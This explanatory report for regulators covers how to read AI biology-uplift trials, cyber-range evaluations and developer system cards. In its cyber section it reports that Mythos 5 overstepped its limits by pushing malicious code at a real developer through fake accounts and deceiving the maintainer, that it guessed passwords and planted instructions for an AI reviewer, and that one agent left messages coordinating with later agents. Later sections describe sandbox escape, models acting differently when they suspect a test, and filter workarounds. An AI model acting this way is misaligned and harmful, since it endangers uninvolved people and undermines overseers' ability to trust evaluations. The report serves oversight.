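*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published laboratory trial of uplift, which took place in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

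Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no technical help in the laboratory. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block content about dangerous biology. The researchers blocked AI tools on the other group's devices, though four people in that group later reported using AI occasionally to study.

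The five tasks were harmless substitutes for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not the method, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

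The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only nine people completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

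The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if the models made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Only the last row meets that threshold, and it is weaker evidence than it looks because leaving out people who stopped attending can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, and testing several outcomes makes it more likely that one will be significant by luck.

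There were other signs that AI helped. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. The researchers also combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

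According to a METR post by one of the trial's authors, the study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using cheaper tests for each new model in between.

### How to read "no significant uplift"

A simpler trial shows how this phrase can mislead. Suppose there are 50 people in each arm, and 10 succeed without the model and 18 with it. The success rates are 20% and 36%, a difference of 16 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

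√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 50) ≈ 0.088, or 8.8 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about −1 to 33 percentage points. Because it includes zero, a company could truthfully report "no significant uplift". An official would be wrong to read that as "no uplift", because the best estimate is that the model nearly doubled the success rate, and the data are also compatible with a model that helps an extra 33 people in every 100 succeed.

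The trial is too small. With 200 people per arm and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 7 to 25 percentage points, and the company would have to report significant uplift even though the model was no more dangerous. A company that wants a reassuring result therefore has a reason to keep its trials small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. It lists no such trial for six other developers.

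In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift studies should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. In their example, if that effect is 16 points, the trial needs about 200 people per arm. With 50 per arm, it would miss the effect more than half the time.

They also recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how much uplift is tolerable and claim the model is safe only if the data rule out anything larger. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 10 percentage points. Even if exactly 10 people had succeeded in each arm, the interval would have run from about −16 to 16 points, so the trial could not have shown that the model was safe.

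The Active Site trial had the same problem. Its planners assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The result still counts against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase.

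Officials can also read too much into a positive result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, so it compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a large improvement, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline.

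The comparison group matters too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared novices who used the AI company's Beam model with novices who used Kimi K3, a model from another developer. This is a sensible way to find out whether releasing Beam adds to the existing danger, but the trial could find no difference between the models even if both helped a great deal.

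Even a precise uplift figure doesn't measure the change in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker also needs a motive, materials and time, which the model may not provide.

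### Is laboratory skill still a barrier?

Some people took the Active Site result as evidence that tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to learn from text, still protects the public. Both groups in the study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, disputes this. It argues that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, although learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure can take years, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit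 knowledge. But hardly anyone completed all the core tasks, even though the laboratory and materials were provided free.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations, found that many novices in the AI group had requested several materials for the DNA task, then used the wrong ones. The task had first seemed to show that novices lacked manual skill, because 56 of the 60 people in the group who requested materials had apparently requested the right ones, but only 12 made the right product. The later analysis found that only 29 people had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

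The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41% could be too high for novices in general. Still, the models' bad advice was clearly part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A trial of mid-2025 models is therefore weak evidence that today's models are safe.

The British government's tests also point to greater uplift. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI checked feasibility in a laboratory. This finding does not contradict Active Site's, because writing a feasible procedure is different from carrying it out.

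### Novices or experts?

There are many novices, but most are far from being able to build a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the users Anthropic blocked over possible weapons work in September 2026 were scientists, so a test on beginners would not have covered users like them.

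Success is easier to define when testing novices, because they can follow an established procedure to a known result. When experts design something new, evaluators have no known result to compare it with. METR adds that experts are harder to recruit and that the research itself is more dangerous. Developers have therefore relied on small numbers of specialists. MCNAIR, in an outside review of Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, found that the key evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. A group that small can explain in detail where a model went wrong but can't reliably estimate how often it would help.

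### With or without safeguards

A model that refuses every dangerous question may be unable to help, or it may be able to help a great deal but have good safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should test models both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards estimates the damage if someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards, and testing with them shows whether they work. For a model that anyone can download, the test without safeguards matters more, because users can train the refusals away.

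Companies can fairly object that results from the unprotected version exaggerate the danger from ordinary users, because nobody outside the firm normally uses it. But safeguards sometimes fail. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI didn't mention any difficulty getting past them. That figure is weak evidence of how often the models refused, and it covers only models from 2025.

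SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show what an evaluator can learn from testing several versions of the same model. In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The model refused every request with all its safeguards on, but an early version refused only 2.1% with the separate filters off, so the model's own training provided almost no protection if a filter failed. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters. SecureBio would have missed the fault if it had tested only the public product. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they had limited access to other versions.

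### Which skills carry over

The skill of interpreting results transfers fully from content regulation. An official who knows what they can conclude from finding no violations in a sample of 3,000 posts will understand why a finding of "no significant uplift" needs a confidence interval.

Some trial design skills carry over from online safety research. A researcher who has tested whether a warning stops teenagers from sharing an intimate image already knows about random assignment, ethics approval and registering a plan in advance. They would have to learn how to control which models participants use, and would need a biologist to define success and choose a harmless substitute for the dangerous work.

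Experience with vulnerable or hostile users is also partly useful here. Researchers who work with children or abuse survivors know how to get consent and protect people from distressing or dangerous material. Those who study offenders know that a determined person behaves differently from a paid volunteer. Most of Zhang's participants on written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist. An attacker would try again after a refusal, and someone who has studied offenders could help design a trial that accounts for this.

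Trust-and-safety work such as moderation, age checks and takedowns does not teach people to judge which step is the bottleneck, and a short course in biology would not be enough. In the DNA task, a good statistician could see that 56 people had apparently correct materials and 12 succeeded, and reasonably conclude that the others had failed at the bench. To find the mistake, someone had to read the laboratory notebooks and know which combinations could work. Even specialists get this wrong, as Active Site's planners did when they overestimated how many novices would finish.

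Governments get this expertise from a small number of places. Britain has its own institute, UK AISI, whose scientists compare models with experts and run laboratory studies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in 2025 that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In the United States, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, has run a pilot trial with employees who had never done this kind of laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the trial.

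Much of the remaining expertise comes from outside government. In Reflection's trial, two external specialists and a contractor's in-house experts decided what a workable plan must contain and how much each part should count. Active Site consulted virologists and national security experts. It also took funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the trial. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says the organization briefs senior decision-makers on how outside evaluations work and how to interpret them. SecureBio also helped write the virology test, ran it on GPT-6.2 Astra and took part in the reanalysis of Active Site's trial. A regulator with no biologist on staff would find it hard to get a second opinion.

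## Measuring what a model can do in a cyberattack

Cyber evaluators can test a model more realistically than biologists, who have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous work. They can build a network, let the model attack it and see whether it gets in. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a test on Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Anthropic had considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

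### AISI's test of Mythos Preview

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has had to keep making the tasks harder. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged the results over five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

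Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps, moving from one machine to the next. AISI tests this with simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from scouting the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

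The 20 hours are an estimate of working time. They show how large the task is, but not how often a specialist would finish it, so the result doesn't show that the model is better than a specialist.

Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment). It got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack the operational technology. About a month later AISI tested a newer version, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

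Ten attempts are too few to show that one version is better than the other at The Last Ones. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as three successes against six about 37% of the time. The three successes at Cooling Tower are more informative because they show that the newer version can do something no model had done before.

### Trying hard enough

A test can understate a model's ability if testers give it too few attempts. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

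| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

Even a low success rate matters in a cyberattack, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, a team that makes five attempts will see only failures more than three-quarters of the time, and may report that the model lacks the ability. Even ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

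The calculation has limits. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail for the same reason however often testers repeat the task. Evaluators can start again with a clean copy, but an attacker can't always retry, because a failed attempt on a real network may alert its owners.

Elicitation also includes how long each attempt lasts. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. The model was still making progress at the limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens. The three successes in ten therefore apply to that limit, and probably understate how often an attacker using more tokens would succeed. Evaluators who compare two models have to give them the same token limit, or they may mistake the effect of extra computing for a difference in skill.

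Small improvements at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish the range 30% of the time. At 98% per step it would finish 52% of the time, and at 90% only 3%. A better tool or a clearer prompt could account for most of that difference. This is one reason to count completed steps as well as completed attacks.

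Someone who has repeatedly tested an image filter will already understand that more attempts raise the chance of at least one success. Finding out why an attempt stalled is harder. The model may lack the skill to exploit a weakness, a program it relies on may have crashed, or the testers may have misconfigured the network. Telling these causes apart requires someone who can read a record of the attack and knows what a competent intruder would have tried next.

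### What the simulated network left out

The ranges lacked active defenders and much of the security software that companies use, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and planned ranges with monitoring and a live response to intrusions.

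According to Epoch AI, sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good argument against treating Mythos as unique, but it also means that companies with badly defended networks have two capable models to worry about. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Both models substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though this could be a one-time jump.

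### The July 2026 incident

To find the most a model could do, AISI routinely gave it internet access and switched off the developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Both choices are good for that purpose, but in July 2026 they let models act against people who had nothing to do with the test.

AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

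In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target will later install. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and searched there for related projects. It chose one that belonged to a real developer with no connection to the test.

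Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to the project's maintainer, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. A member of the public grew suspicious, opened the code on an isolated system and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to correct the code, and tried to put the malicious part back. The maintainer never approved the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

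Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer running the evaluation in six of the eight less serious runs, and tried to plant instructions for an AI code reviewer in five.

AISI had deliberately left the internet open, so the models had not broken out of their test environment. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement. Some of its instructions also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with such instructions. An impossible task probably pushes a model towards stranger methods, but this is only part of the explanation,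 because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. This behaviour is alarming, and it also makes the calculation for 20 attempts unreliable, because that calculation assumes each attempt starts afresh and here one run could help the next. An evaluator who searched only the test machines would not have known about the messages.

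A platform investigator would have recognised much of this, including the fake identities, the coordinated pressure on one person and the edits that made old comments look harmless. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service and helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind. An investigator's experience would be useful for deciding what a live monitor should flag, but not for working out how to let a model download the tools it needed while stopping it from contacting strangers, which is a network engineering problem.

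### Containing the next test

AISI no longer grants internet access by default in its cyber tests. Staff must justify it each time, and AISI is building controls that allow only particular connections. It is also adding monitors that can block an action during a test. In July, its general security system raised the alarm only after the fact. AISI now also requires someone to check that each task can be solved within the rules. In its October account, AISI (2026) says that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

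Other specialists have made related mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber evaluations that an outside partner had built for it. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet. To check for more cases, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. The review found no other incidents as severe. Few evaluators could read that many records, so they have to trust one model to check another.

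### Why Mythos 5 attacked a real person

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real people outside the exercise. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, and let the model continue. Another program simulated the internet's responses, so nothing reached the outside world.

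With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model often gave poor reasons for claiming that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. Programmers who use Claude as an assistant often keep such a file, so it isn't evidence of that. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue, so Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of "motivated reasoning". An examiner who had never worked with programmers might have found the argument about the file convincing.

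The researchers then wrote 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would do the same, and measured how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
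| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a zero in the table, but their written reasons for holding back differed. Opus 5.5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. A regulator who saw only the table would miss this difference and rate the two models equally safe.

It is also unclear why Anthropic's newer models did so much better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI's researchers point out that the newer models also said far more often that they might be in a test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

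### When a model suspects a test

The problem has grown since. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Considering the possibility may be enough to change what a model does, even if the model isn't sure.

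A model might attack outsiders in 20% of the runs it believes are real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 96% of evaluation runs, evaluators would see attacks in only 0.8% of them. If it suspected a test in 5% of similar situations in real use, it would attack in 19% of them, about 24 times the rate seen in the evaluation.

More runs do not solve the problem of a model suspecting that it is being tested. Normally, 300 runs without an attack would show with 95% confidence that the true attack rate is below about 1%. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of those runs, only 12 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and 12 runs without an attack are compatible with a rate as high as 22%. Those 12 may also be unusual scenarios, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down.

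Nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 behaves like the imaginary model. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity and its words, and concluded that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair because readers need that estimate to correct the test result.

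A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would avoid if they were real. In 89% of runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in such runs as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had made the same claim about a real person.

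A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines tests of ability less, at least when the model succeeds. A model that takes over a network has the skill to do so, whatever it suspects. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises the test could be holding back.

Evaluators therefore want tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work, and the obvious way to get them is to use the real internet. After July, AISI moved away from this and tested GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks entirely in simulation, so that no action could reach anyone (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, AISI, 2026). The drawback was that the model almost constantly suspected its tools were fake. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers keep track of models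 are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### Ofcom's letter to communications providers

Ofcom regulates the security of telecoms networks as well as online safety. It wrote to communications providers about Mythos, in coordination with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on protecting their systems. Ofcom did not test the model. It already deals with the companies that would have to act, so it could be useful without building its own cyber range.

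To use AISI's evaluation, however, Ofcom's staff have to know how the simulated network differs from a provider's. The Last Ones imitated an undefended company network. Parts of a provider's office network might resemble that, but the equipment that carries calls may be quite different. A telecoms security engineer can judge which systems are similarly exposed, but years of work on illegal content would not help someone make that judgment.

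They also need to know which results show only the minimum a model can do. An official who read in April that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, and concluded that industrial systems were safe from such models, would have been wrong by the middle of May. AISI estimates that capabilities double every 4.7 months, which means they grow nearly sixfold in a year. A regulator should therefore ask which version AISI tested, when, and with what budget, and arrange to hear about the next test before its advice goes out of date.

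How much more a regulator needs to understand depends on what it wants to do. After the Mythos Preview test, AISI recommended basic precautions, such as installing security updates promptly, controlling who has access to systems and keeping comprehensive logs. That advice would be the same whether the model had solved the range in one attempt out of ten or in all ten. A regulator can pass the advice on, and check whether providers follow it, with only a rough grasp of elicitation.

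If Ofcom instead ordered the provider to replace expensive equipment, or to install every update within a day, the provider's own experts could point out that AISI's range had no defenders and that the model made only ten attempts. Ofcom would then need someone who could explain how much those limits matter for that provider's network and ask AISI precise questions. Anyone who has audited a platform would be familiar with some of these questions, such as whether the instructions contained errors and whether the evaluators kept full records of every run. But an auditor who had never seen an agent leave something behind for its next attempt might not think to ask whether that could have happened.

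## Reading a developer's safety documents

Most officials who oversee a frontier model will read its developer's documents rather than ever test the model themselves, much as content regulators read a platform's own account of its risks. In both cases, the company writing the document wants to keep its product on the market.

### A platform's risk assessment

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must cover four groups of harm: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to health, children and wellbeing, including gender-based violence. For each group, they must consider how their recommendations, moderation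 and advertising contribute, then choose reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risk. They later publish the assessment, but may remove confidential material.

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to far more services, many of them small. Each service works through a list of illegal harms, from terrorism to fraud, and rates how likely its users are to encounter each one and how serious the effects would be. It must take account of Ofcom's "risk profiles", which list features, such as livestreaming, that tend to raise particular risks. It must also keep a written record of the assessment.

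A reader of either document checks whether the features it covers match those in the product, whether its ratings fit the complaints and moderation records, and whether there is evidence that each safety measure works. The reader can often check a statement about a feature by opening the app.

### A frontier developer's model report

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a signatory must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

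The developer must describe how it trained the model, what the model can do and tends to do, which versions exist, and how people have used it, including to build or test other models. It must give its evaluation results, explain its safeguards and its security against theft, and attach any reports by outside evaluators. It must justify its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable and state what would make that justification fail. For each relevant evaluation, it must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks.

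| | Platform risk assessment | Frontier model report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A service and its features | A model, often in several versions |
| Main evidence | Complaints, moderation records, user research | Evaluations, mostly from before release |
| Typical omission | A feature that nobody assessed | An ability that nobody tested |
| A reader's own check | Use the service | Run the model, sometimes without safeguards |

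The public usually sees a different document, called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, is more than 200 pages long and covers much of the same material as a model report.

### Faults that a content regulator would notice

The most basic fault in a safety document is a missing risk. Vergnolle could see that X's risk assessments ignored Grok because Grok was visible on X. A reader of model reports can make a similar check by comparing the new report with the last one, with the Code's four risks and with recent incidents. If a developer has dropped a test, the reader should ask why. A missing test for a new ability is harder to notice, because the reader first has to suspect that the model has the ability.

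Another fault is a safety measure with no evidence behind it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. A reader can't tell from the percentage whether the filters have stopped refusing honest users or now miss more dangerous requests. That requires both filters' recall on the same set of harmful requests, which anyone who has audited a moderation system would know to ask for.

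Companies can also choose a denominator that makes a problem look rare. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. It reports that these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. At 500 completions per task, a rate of 0.01% would affect nearly 5% of tasks if the cases were spread at random. But the cases may have clustered in a few tasks, so a reader also needs to know how many tasks were affected.

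Developers also sometimes discount a threshold once a model reaches it. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated (models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart) and the targets were simulated people. Both criticisms are reasonable. But Anthropic knew before it ran the test that the targets were simulated, so a reader should ask what score would have counted as conclusive and what will replace the test.

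In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about biology. Teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 to write research plans, and no plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is still below the CB-2 threshold for help with new weapons, but wants to know what number would have crossed it. Without that number, readers can see that the model is improving but not how close it is to the threshold. Readers can notice this omission without knowing biology, but they would need considerable knowledge of it to say where the threshold should be.

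### Questions about the model itself

Other questions, such as what data went into the model, have no close equivalent on a platform. Anthropic describes the training data for Mythos 5.1 in one paragraph, without quantities, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Mowshowitz found no meaningful changes in the equivalent section for Mythos 5.2. An expert reader would want to know whether the developer removed dangerous biology papers and whether the training data included any test questions, which would inflate the scores.

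The reader also needs to understand the computing power used in training. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model multiplies its number of parameters (adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens it processes, then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters that processes 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. The formula leaves out the computing used to generate synthetic data, and it can miss much of the computing used in later training by trial and error. A large increase in computing since the previous model is a reason to expect new abilities and to distrust test results carried over from that model.

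The reader needs to know which version of a model each result describes. Developers save "snapshots" of a model during training, and may also keep a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Anthropic tested the final snapshots of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 unless it notes otherwise, and says it will specify which of the two it used. But it describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity and in another as having "no safeguards", and a refusal rate means something different in each case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the newer pair are also a single model with different safeguards, so only the Fable results show what the public can get from it.

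A test result also depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities. Under the Code, their effort should match what a realistic attacker could manage. A reader should look for the number of attempts, the tools and the token limit, and treat a low score as uninformative if the document omits them. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself, so outsiders had few chances to try harder.

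Finally, the reader needs to know what the model did inside the company before release. The public is rarely at risk when a social network lets its staff try a new feature, but a frontier model can write code on its developer's systems and speed up the development of its successor. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. To assess internal use, a reader would need to know when it began, what permissions the model had, and how much of its work anyone monitored.

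### From 39% to 3.1%

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In its November 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This looks like a 92% reduction in bad behaviour.

Two weeks later Anthropic published a related test called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test, which gives an agent a routine task in a flawed sandbox and leaves something useful just outside. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the 39% and 3.1% come from a separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios. Siren still helps in interpreting those figures, because Anthropic has published more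 about it. A reader needs to know at least eight things before calling the change an improvement.

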